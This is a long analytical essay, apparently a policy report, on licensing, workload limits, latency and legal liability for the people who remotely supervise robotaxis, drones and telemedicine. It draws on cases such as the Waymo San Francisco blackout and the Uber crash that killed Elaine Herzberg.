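McKay's questionnaire alone would not have been enough under either system. India would have required at least a video call with a new patient, because fluoxetine is not an over-the-counter medicine there. In Australia, Hageseth would have had to justify never speaking to McKay.

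The last duty is the most useful one to compare with vehicles. Germany's rule on technical supervisors and poor data is similar, but California's rules for remote assistants concentrate on training and quick emergency response, and do not expressly require an assistant to refuse to answer when the picture is unclear. India's guidelines also called for every doctor who practises telemedicine to take a special online course, on the reasonable assumption that a medical degree does not cover the limits of seeing patients by camera.

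### When states waived their licensing rules

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, almost every American state temporarily let doctors licensed in other states treat its residents remotely. This made it possible to study the effects of loosening the rule that doctors must be licensed where the patient is.

A study of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covered about 8.4 million patients who had a telemedicine visit in the first half of 2021. About 5% of them had at least one with a clinician in another state. People who lived within about 15 miles of a state border accounted for 57% of the out-of-state visits. In 63% of the out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. Cancer patients used out-of-state care more than most patients did.

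The waivers therefore seem to have mainly helped patients keep doctors they already had, rather than creating a national market in which patients looked for new ones. They were also temporary, which gave companies little reason to build services around them, so a permanent change could have a larger effect.

The waivers expired at different times, so researchers could compare states instead of relying on a simple count. *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships* compared patients in three states where waivers ended in mid-2021 with patients in five where they continued for at least another year. *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) used similar variation between states, and insurance claims from about two million people, to study remote mental health care.

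These designs measure access well but quality poorly, because an insurance claim records that a visit took place, not whether the doctor missed a diagnosis or the patient complained. The waivers therefore provide decent evidence that patients value out-of-state care, but weak evidence that it is as safe as local care. Because so many patients already knew their doctors, the results also may not apply to first consultations with strangers.

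Research on permanent reforms has the same limitation. *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, 2023) compares doctors before and after their states joined the compact, making use of the different years in which states joined. Joining led to a modest 3% increase in doctors' out-of-state practices.

Some states go further than the compact and recognise licences from anywhere in the country. NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* summarises a study of health surveys from 2018 to 2023, which found that more people had a personal doctor and fewer went without care because of cost after such reforms.

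### The case for local licensing

Medical boards defend the place-of-patient rule mainly as a way to hold doctors accountable. A patient in Ohio can complain to Ohio's board, which knows Ohio's law and can order the doctor to hand over records. If the doctor held only a California licence, the patient would have to persuade California's board to spend its money on protecting someone outside its state. Boards also argue that doctors need to know local services. A doctor who realises during a video call that a patient is having a stroke has to know how to get an ambulance to the right address.

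Critics reply that the rule keeps good doctors away from people who need them. *Making Health Care Better Through Licensure Reform*, from the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri, says that only about 3% of America's more than 900,000 doctors can treat patients in that state. That figure overstates the problem, since most doctors elsewhere have no wish to treat Missourians. But rural areas do have a shortage, and a specialist in a rare disease may be the only suitable doctor for hundreds of miles.

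The boards' argument about accountability is stronger than their argument about local knowledge. Local knowledge matters, but a licence hardly tests it, and a doctor who moves from one end of Texas to the other doesn't need a new one. Accountability requires only that the patient's state can investigate and punish the doctor. Florida's register allows this without a full second licence, so it can provide most of the extra supply the critics want while leaving the boards most of their power.

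### Discipline when nobody is hurt

Suppose a radiologist reads a brain scan for a distant hospital and reports no bleeding, although the image shows some. A colleague spots the mistake in time, and the patient recovers fully. The patient has no negligence claim, because the mistake caused no damage. A medical board can still obtain the scan, ask other radiologists whether a competent reader would have missed the bleeding, and review the radiologist's other reports.

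In California, the grounds for disciplining a doctor include gross negligence, repeated negligent acts and incompetence, none of which requires an injured patient. A single ordinary mistake is usually not enough. The state medical board can reprimand a doctor, order retraining or supervision, restrict what the doctor does, or revoke the licence. American boards also report serious sanctions to a national data bank, which hospitals must check before they let a doctor practise there.

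The radiologist's job is similar to that of the Waymo assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin. Both viewed an image remotely and answered a question that affected someone's safety. Nobody was hurt in Austin either. Waymo could retrain or decertify the assistant, but no independent body could investigate whether a competent assistant would have made the same mistake, or whether this one had made it before.

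California's permits for remote drivers and the FAA's certificates for drone pilots also give regulators some power over individuals, but mostly when someone breaks a rule or has a poor driving record. A medical board can punish a doctor for poor judgement even if the doctor followed every written rule, because other doctors can say what a competent colleague would have done. Remote assistance is so new that few people outside the companies have enough experience to judge an operator's decisions in this way.

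Medical boards can also discipline doctors for conduct outside clinical work. *The Nexus Necessity*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, describes courts that upheld discipline for repeated alcohol-related convictions without proof that drinking had affected the doctor's practice. This may protect patients before anything goes wrong, but it also gives a board considerable power over someone's private life and livelihood. That power is easier to justify for a surgeon than for an hourly worker who remotely assists self-driving cars.

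Discipline also depends on somebody noticing misconduct. The Los Angeles Times' *State Chasing Web Medics Who Prescribe Sight Unseen* reported in 2003 that regulators had revoked six doctors' licences over internet prescribing in four years, while many states had not punished anyone. Patients usually know their doctor's name, but a robotaxi passenger rarely knows that a remote assistant was involved, and couldn't complain about that person without the company's records.

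Medical boards have less power over employers than over clinicians. If a company pays radiologists by the scan and sets a pace that makes mistakes likely, the board can discipline a radiologist who misses bleeding on a scan, but it often has no authority over the company.

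## How many machines one person can supervise

A licence can show that someone knows the rules of the road, but it does not increase how much they can attend to at once. Experimental estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. The gap is understandable because a person who watches machines continuously has far less time for each one than a person who only responds to requests for help.

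### Attention during long watches

People who wait for a rare event get worse at noticing it as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they soon began to miss more of them.

Railways tried to solve the problem by requiring drivers to press a pedal or button regularly to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), early trials showed that drivers learn to respond automatically and can keep doing so while losing track of what is happening around them. Control room staff who had to click "still watching" every few minutes would probably do the same.

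*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), from Coventry University, reports the most relevant recent experiment on remote vehicle supervision. In it, 24 people monitored simulated automated vehicles in fleets of three, five, seven and nine. They only had to spot vehicles that needed help and pass them to an imaginary colleague. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could manage nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micromanage and called for help the vehicle did not need.

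This is good evidence that too little work can also cause mistakes. It is less informative about long watches, because each trial lasted only 15 minutes. Each vehicle also presented a difficult case roughly every ten minutes, so a person with nine vehicles faced nearly one a minute, whereas a real night shift might go for hours without one.

Air traffic control has a longer research record, but even there the evidence comes mainly from simulators. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review that includes six studies of remote control towers, found no lapse-prediction model that researchers had validated on live operations. Regulators can therefore be confident that attention declines, but they can't be confident about how many hours a remote supervisor can safely work.

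### Catching up with the scene

Waymo's assistants don't have to monitor cars for long periods because they respond only when a car sends a request, but they start each case knowing nothing about the scene.

Most research on this problem concerns drivers inside automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of how long these drivers take to resume control when the car asks them to. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tended to take longer if they had been doing something mentally demanding.

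A remote assistant probably needs longer to respond than a driver in the car, who can feel it moving and look around. The assistant has to work everything out from camera images of a street they may never have seen. Comparable timings for remote staff are lacking. A driver can also take the controls before understanding the situation, for example before noticing a cyclist.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how well drone supervisors keep track of a whole fleet. Six professional pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D model of a site and supervised simulated building inspections by up to 15 drones. The pilots' measured awareness of the mission and its hazards held up with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts.

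Six pilots is a very small sample, but the design work revealed a useful trade-off. When an early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the drone a pilot selected and followed it, pilots could take over faster but lost track of the other drones. The team replaced the automatic zoom with a gentler one.

### Trusting the machine's own reports

Supervisors with many machines have to rely on what the machines report about themselves. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) examined this in the Coventry experiment. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long it had been stopped, and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, which meant the vehicle had stopped but predicted it would move again soon.

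In each trial, the researchers switched off the amber alert for one vehicle's last stop. Without the alert, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that did. The alert had apparently been reassuring people.

The text messages had an even stronger effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They had been told what the signals meant, and the signals were often right, so these results don't prove blind trust. But a supervisor who nearly always follows a vehicle's signals adds little protection when those signals are wrong. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day may fall into the same habit.

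A car may also fail to ask for help when it needs it. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

### Latency

Delay on the data link is the easiest of these limits to measure. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.1 metres during the shorter delay and 3.5 during the longer one.

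A remote driver would face that delay in both directions. If the two are equal, the car travels 4.2 metres with domestic staff and 6.9 with overseas staff before it begins to respond, not counting the driver's own reaction time. Even the domestic figure would exceed Germany's limit of 0.2 seconds for the whole loop. (The two directions can differ a lot. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's data take 300 milliseconds to reach its staff and 80 to return.)

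The warning about 300 milliseconds in the senator's report comes from a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, which compared added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. Performance was clearly worse at 300 milliseconds but not significantly worse at 150. The 300-millisecond delay caused particular trouble on a difficult course around traffic cones, although people often coped with it in simpler or slower tasks.

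*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports a less clear result. In a simulator, 25 people each completed five drives past hazards such as roadworks and pedestrians, with different delays and video quality. They made more steering corrections with 300 milliseconds of added delay than with 100. The estimated crash rate was also 2.3 times as high, but crashes were rare and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so chance could explain the difference. The simulator had a delay of 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any, so even the best condition was poor by German standards.

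The vehicle's own machinery can also delay its response. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a steering command and the car's response in a test with a real car on a 5G network, and concludes that the system was safe only below 20 km/h.

Latency matters much less for giving advice than for remote driving. A remote driver steers by a slightly old picture and must keep correcting the car's path, so any extra delay makes each correction later. A remote assistant answers a question once, often while the car is stationary, and the software is supposed to check the answer against what its sensors detect now. Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, the extra tenth of a second each way to the Philippines adds about 4% to the reply time.

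That makes latency a weak argument against overseas assistants. But the total age of the information still matters. If a school bus switches on its red lights while an assistant is studying the picture, the assistant's answer may be out of date by the time it reaches the car, wherever the assistant sits.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

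$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person takes to give it that attention. If a delivery robot can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can help nine others while it runs, so the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is ten.

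The formula assumes that the machines are alike, that they work independently, and that their requests arrive one after another with no gaps or overlaps. It also assumes that the person never tires and always notices when a machine needs help. *IT* should include the time the person spends catching up with the scene, which is easy to leave out. The result is therefore an upper limit, and real teams may reach their limit with far fewer machines. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments by Olsen and Wood in which the gains from adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

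#### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

Waymo's figures from February 2026 come to about 43 cars per assistant. For one assistant to supervise 43 cars, each car must be able to run without help for 42 times as long as the assistant spends helping it. Each car can therefore use at most one forty-third of the assistant's time, or about 84 seconds per hour.

| Time per request | Time the car must run alone | Most requests per car per hour |
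|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 minutes | 8.4 |
| 30 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.8 |
| 2 minutes | 84 minutes | 0.7 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates of how much help the cars get. Assistants cannot be busy every second, and some of the 70 belong to a team that handles crashes, police and towing. But some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging, which leaves more time for the rest.

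Mileage provides a check that does not depend on how many cars are on the road. Seventy people on duty at all times supply about 42 million seconds of work a week. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles in that time, so they can receive at most about 10.6 seconds of help per mile on average.

The ratio of 70 to 3,000 shows that people spend little time on each car, but the cars may still request help often. If each answer took ten seconds, the staff could provide one for every mile driven. Waymo also says that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies, so there may be many more requests than answers. Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, is therefore wrong to treat the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input.

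### What happens when many cars ask at once

A remote operator's average workload can be low even while cars are stuck waiting for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manual tasks, estimates how busy one operator would be by multiplying the number of robots by the share of time each needs help. For ten robots, the estimate ranged from 8.5% to 30.8% of the operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many robots can call for help at once or how long they might wait.

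A ten-minute surge in requests can overwhelm remote assistants while barely changing their average workload for the day. If 35 assistants are free to answer questions about broken traffic lights, and each answer takes 30 seconds, together they can handle 70 requests a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes for an answer. The company would need 50 assistants to stop the queue from growing.

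#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion.

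In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. By its account, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

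Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the outage. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. The local transport authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

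City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The outage violated two of the fan-out formula's assumptions, because requests arrived together from a shared cause and the cars did not operate independently. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who handled each request separately could tell a car to go while another car was blocking it.

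Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the software determined how often the cars sent confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and kept them as the fleet grew. It has since added an internal alert for surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them.

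Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper than keeping hundreds of people on standby. It is reasonable for dark traffic signals, which the cars had already crossed thousands of times, but it would be a worse solution for encounters with school buses. When a company removes a question, it also removes a human check, so a regulator should want to know which questions it has removed.

### What regulators can require

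Regulators could set a fixed ratio of people to machines. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, and California dropped the same ratio from SB 1246. The Coventry experiment somewhat supports a limit of five to seven vehicles for continuous monitoring, and suggests that three may be too few. It does not support any ratio for assistants who wait for requests, because they do a different job.

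Some commercial plans go well beyond the range tested in experiments. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, note that some would have one person supervise over 30 vehicles, and argue that human limits should decide which remote jobs companies create. The evidence supports their argument for monitoring, but for assistance, 30 could be cautious or reckless depending on how often the vehicles request help.

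Response-time duties regulate what the public experiences. California's rule that staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds addresses the 53-minute wait in San Francisco. The evidence for the rule is that failure, not an experiment showing that 30 seconds is the right limit. A company could also meet the rule by hiring more people to answer the phone while requests from its cars piled up. A deadline can also encourage people to rush, so a regulator that sets one should look at errors too. Waymo already judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time.

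Another option is for the manufacturer or operating company to declare how many machines one person can handle, as the American drone proposal would have companies do for flight coordinators. Research on interfaces supports setting a separate limit for each system. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles and three ways of guiding the vehicles. People resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide the vehicle's trajectory, so a limit that suits one company's software could be wrong for another's.

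The weakness is that the company gains from declaring a high number. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Regulators could instead ask the company to simulate a blackout across a third of a city, with an ordinary night shift on duty, and report the longest wait and the number of wrong answers. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Koopman and the engineering professor Missy Cummings want additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure the operator can handle large-scale failures. The blackout simulation would fit well among those requirements.

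Fatigue plans have the firmest scientific basis, since the decline in attention is well established, but the research does not show what a good schedule looks like, and companies have chosen very different ones. Aurora gives its assistants 12-hour shifts, with three or four days off after each run of shifts. May Mobility's staff work just under seven hours a day and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's longer shifts may be less tiring than they sound if requests are rare, though quiet nights can also cause problems.

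The companies could find out whether people make more mistakes in the eleventh hour of a shift than in the second. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, Aurora records its sessions, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. A regulator could require them to report errors by hour of the shift, which would show any difference within months.

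## Who is liable or prosecuted when supervision fails

Someone who is hurt by a remote supervisor's mistake and sues for negligence must first show that the supervisor owed them a duty of care. That may look difficult when the supervisor spent ten seconds on the case and never had contact with the victim. American courts do not seem to have ruled on this for remote assistants of driverless cars, but they have ruled on it for doctors who gave brief advice from a distance.

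### When a duty arises

The Vermont Supreme Court's *White v. Harris* (2011) concerned a 14-year-old girl with long-standing mental health problems. In August 2006, she had one 90-minute video session with a psychiatrist who was running a study of remote psychiatry. He sent her treatment team a diagnosis and recommendations, and stated in writing that he would prescribe nothing and provide no follow-up. Ten months later she died by suicide, after taking drugs that he had neither prescribed nor recommended.

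The girl's parents sued several doctors and providers, including the psychiatrist's employer. The trial court dismissed the claim against the employer because it thought one session was too little contact to create a doctor-patient relationship, and that any relationship had ended with the session. The Vermont Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It found that the psychiatrist had a limited relationship with the girl, and therefore a duty of care, because her treatment team had asked for his expertise, he had evaluated her, and everyone expected his advice to help in treating her. He no longer had to provide care after the contact ended, but he remained responsible for any carelessness during the consultation. The court compared him to a doctor who examines someone once for an insurer. That doctor owes the person less than a family doctor would, but must still do the examination properly.

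In *Warren v. Dinter*, the doctor never saw or spoke to the patient. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court (2019), Susan Warren, aged 54, went to a clinic in August 2014 with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Tests showed an unusually high white blood cell count. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner, suspected an infection and phoned the local hospital, which belonged to a different health system, to have Warren admitted. The hospital randomly assigned the call to Richard Dinter, one of three doctors on call.

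They spoke for about ten minutes. By Simon's account, Dinter said that the cause was probably diabetes and that Warren did not need to be in hospital. Dinter remembers the call differently. Simon then asked a colleague, who agreed that diabetes could explain the blood test, and sent Warren home. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

Two lower courts dismissed the son's claim because Dinter had no doctor-patient relationship with Warren. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed, holding that a doctor can owe a duty of care without such a relationship if it is foreseeable that someone will rely on the doctor's decision and be harmed if that decision is careless. It relied partly on a 1919 case in which a doctor wrongly told parents that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious, and the parents caught it. Simon could not herself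 admit Warren, so Dinter was acting as the hospital's gatekeeper. The court limited its ruling to formal admission decisions and did not decide whether doctors are liable for "curbside consultations", in which one doctor informally asks another's opinion.

Two justices dissented, arguing that Simon had examined the patient, remained responsible for her, and could have ordered more tests or sent her to the emergency department. Dinter had only a short phone call and no access to the records. Miller (2020), in the law review note *Torts*, also considers the court's test too broad and warns that it could end curbside consultations. Minnesota's rule is a minority one, and in many states a malpractice claim still fails without a doctor-patient relationship.

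Neither court decided whether the doctor had actually been careless. Both sent the case back for further proceedings.

### From the telephone to the control room

A remote assistant resembles Dinter in several ways. The company's system sends each request to whoever is free, the car waits for the answer, and the assistant exercises a power the company has given them. The assistant may even be able to see the people at risk on the screen. A court that followed *Warren* would probably find that the assistant in the Austin school-bus incident owed a duty to the children boarding the bus.

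The dissent's argument is weaker for a car than for a nurse, because Simon was a qualified professional who could form her own opinion, and the software in Austin could not. The argument is somewhat stronger when the software can check a suggested path. Even then, the majority in Minnesota noted that one person's breach of the standard of care does not excuse an earlier breach by another.

*White* is more useful on how far the duty extends. An assistant who answers one question would be responsible for that answer but not for the rest of the trip. For example, an assistant who correctly confirms that a lane is clear has done nothing wrong if the car crashes two streets later.

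Crash victims may not need to rely on either case. American courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, and telling a two-tonne car to move creates that risk. The medical cases matter more when a remote assistant leaves a request unanswered, because Dinter's alleged mistake was also a refusal to help.

The assistant's duty matters mainly because the company's vicarious liability depends on it. The appeal in *White* concerned only the psychiatrist's employer. If assistants owed no duty, a victim would have to prove that the company itself was careless, mostly from documents the company holds.

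### The standard of care at a distance

Vermont's malpractice statute holds doctors to the standard of a "reasonably skillful, careful, and prudent health care professional" in a similar practice and similar circumstances. American states generally apply the same standard to remote and in-person care. Patients need the right diagnosis either way, and the doctor is the one who can judge whether a video call is good enough. A lower standard for remote care would give doctors an incentive to work with worse information.

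The standard of care does not require a doctor on a video call to press on a patient's abdomen, but a court would ask whether a careful doctor would have realised that somebody needed to. Under Vermont's 2014 telemedicine statute, skin and eye patients whose images go to a remote specialist can still see the specialist later, either live or face to face.

*Warren* shows that a remote person's liability can depend heavily on what they ask. Simon admitted that she probably did not tell Dinter about Warren's bloated abdomen. A jury might conclude that Dinter could only judge what she told him, or that a careful hospital doctor would have asked more questions before refusing admission. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether he met the standard of care and whether a hospital stay would have saved Warren.

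A remote driver would probably have to meet the ordinary driver's standard. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, although nobody expected her to meet it. By the same reasoning, a remote driver should get no allowance for latency or a narrow camera view, and should slow down or stop, as any driver must in fog. Germany's speed formula for slow connections applies that principle. The principle does not extend to a sudden link failure that the driver could not have anticipated.

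The standard is much less clear for remote assistants, who have no profession or long-established practice behind them. Besides looking at the screen and the queue of requests, a court might ask:

- how old the picture was when the assistant answered
- whether the assistant could reply "not sure", and what the car would then have done
- whether the company's training covered the situation
- whether the assistant followed the company's instructions

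Most of these questions concern the company at least as much as the assistant. If the screen offered only "yes" and "no" and the company scored its staff on speed, a court could find that the assistant acted reasonably and the company did not.

Companies could not rely entirely on the defence that they followed industry practice, because judges can decide that a whole industry's practice is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

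### Strict liability in Germany

Road accident victims in Germany rarely have to prove carelessness. They can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer, and the owner is liable even if the software was at fault. The table uses the account of German law by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

| Party | Basis of liability | Proof of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Harm from the vehicle's operation | Not needed; only force majeure excuses the owner |
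| Driver | Careless driving | The law presumes fault, and the driver must disprove it |
| Technical supervisor | Careless breach of a supervisor's duties | The victim must prove it |
| Manufacturer | Defective product, or carelessness in making it | Not needed for a product claim, but the victim must prove the defect |

It makes sense to treat the technical supervisor more leniently than a driver, because the supervisor mostly responds to the vehicle's signals. Remote drivers presumably fall under the rule for drivers, since Germany's ordinance treats them as drivers. If one person both approves a van's manoeuvres and steers it, the burden of proof would therefore switch when they started steering.

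Victims may still have a reason to sue the supervisor, because liability for proven carelessness has no limit. The owner's strict liability for injuries is capped at €10 million when an automated driving function causes the accident, double the usual amount, and damages from a bus crash could exceed that cap. The supervisor is unlikely to pay much personally, because the owner must buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor, and German labour law generally makes employers bear the cost of an employee's minor carelessness.

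German victims also have better access to evidence. Under section 1g of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), someone with a claim from an accident can demand the relevant stored data from the owner, including connection delays. The owner must store the data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. In the United States, victims would normally have to sue before they could force a company to hand over such records.

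The harder disputes arise after the victim has been compensated, when an insurer that blames the software tries to recover the cost from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because insurers struggle to prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the data. A new EU directive may help because it expressly treats software as a product and makes a defect easier to prove when the technology is very complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

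Criminal law gives supervisors less protection. German prosecutors can charge a person with negligent homicide for ordinary carelessness, but they cannot charge a company with a crime, only seek a fine against it. After a fatal accident, the owner's insurer would compensate the family, but the supervisor would face any criminal charge personally. German courts have had little chance to test these rules because driverless services there are still pilots.

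### Insurers and immunity in Britain

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and it owes nothing to a person in charge who caused the accident by letting the vehicle drive itself when that was inappropriate.

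The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives criminal immunity to the "user-in-charge", someone who sits in the vehicle and could take over but is not driving. While an approved car drives itself, this person is not criminally liable for how it drives, for example if it speeds or drives dangerously. If the car signals them to take over, they lose the immunity when the time allowed for the handover runs out. They remain responsible for matters unrelated to the driving, such as insurance.

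The immunity does not cover control-room staff. They may not need it while they only advise, since driving offences generally apply to people who drive, but someone who took over the steering remotely could be prosecuted. The Act also makes it a crime for a licensed operator to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Most of this is still theoretical because the full scheme is not yet in place.

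### Drones

In the United States, federal rules determine whom the FAA can punish for a drone accident, and state law mostly determines who pays damages. The FAA can fine the remote pilot under Part 107, and a victim can sue both the pilot and the pilot's employer. Even if Part 108 shifts enforcement towards the company, a victim could claim that a flight coordinator was negligent. In Germany, the drone's owner is strictly liable for harm to people and property outside the aircraft and must carry insurance.

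### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-known prosecution of someone who supervised an automated vehicle is that of Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat of an Uber self-driving test car when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. The car, a Volvo that Uber had converted, hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

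#### What the investigators found

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and relied on the operator instead.

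Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact, too late to avoid it. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

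The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross the road there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

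Several of Uber's decisions had made Vasquez's job harder. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

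Vasquez had a valid driving licence and had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks and included avoiding dummy pedestrians on a closed course. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

#### Who faced charges

Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB published its findings about the company eight months later. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

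Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging app on one phone while the television programme played on another. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

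### How far the case reaches remote staff

Vasquez sat in the car, with a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. Her case carries over most easily to a remote driver, who also has to avoid collisions in real time. A remote driver who watched television would probably have no better defence than she did. But latency would use up part of those two to four seconds, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone watching the delayed video could still have stopped in time.

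It is harder to hold someone liable for a supervision failure when they monitor several vehicles. If Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, had been watching five cars from a control room, she could have missed Herzberg while doing exactly what the company asked of her. The Arizona State Law Journal has questioned whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, and each added vehicle makes that expectation more doubtful.

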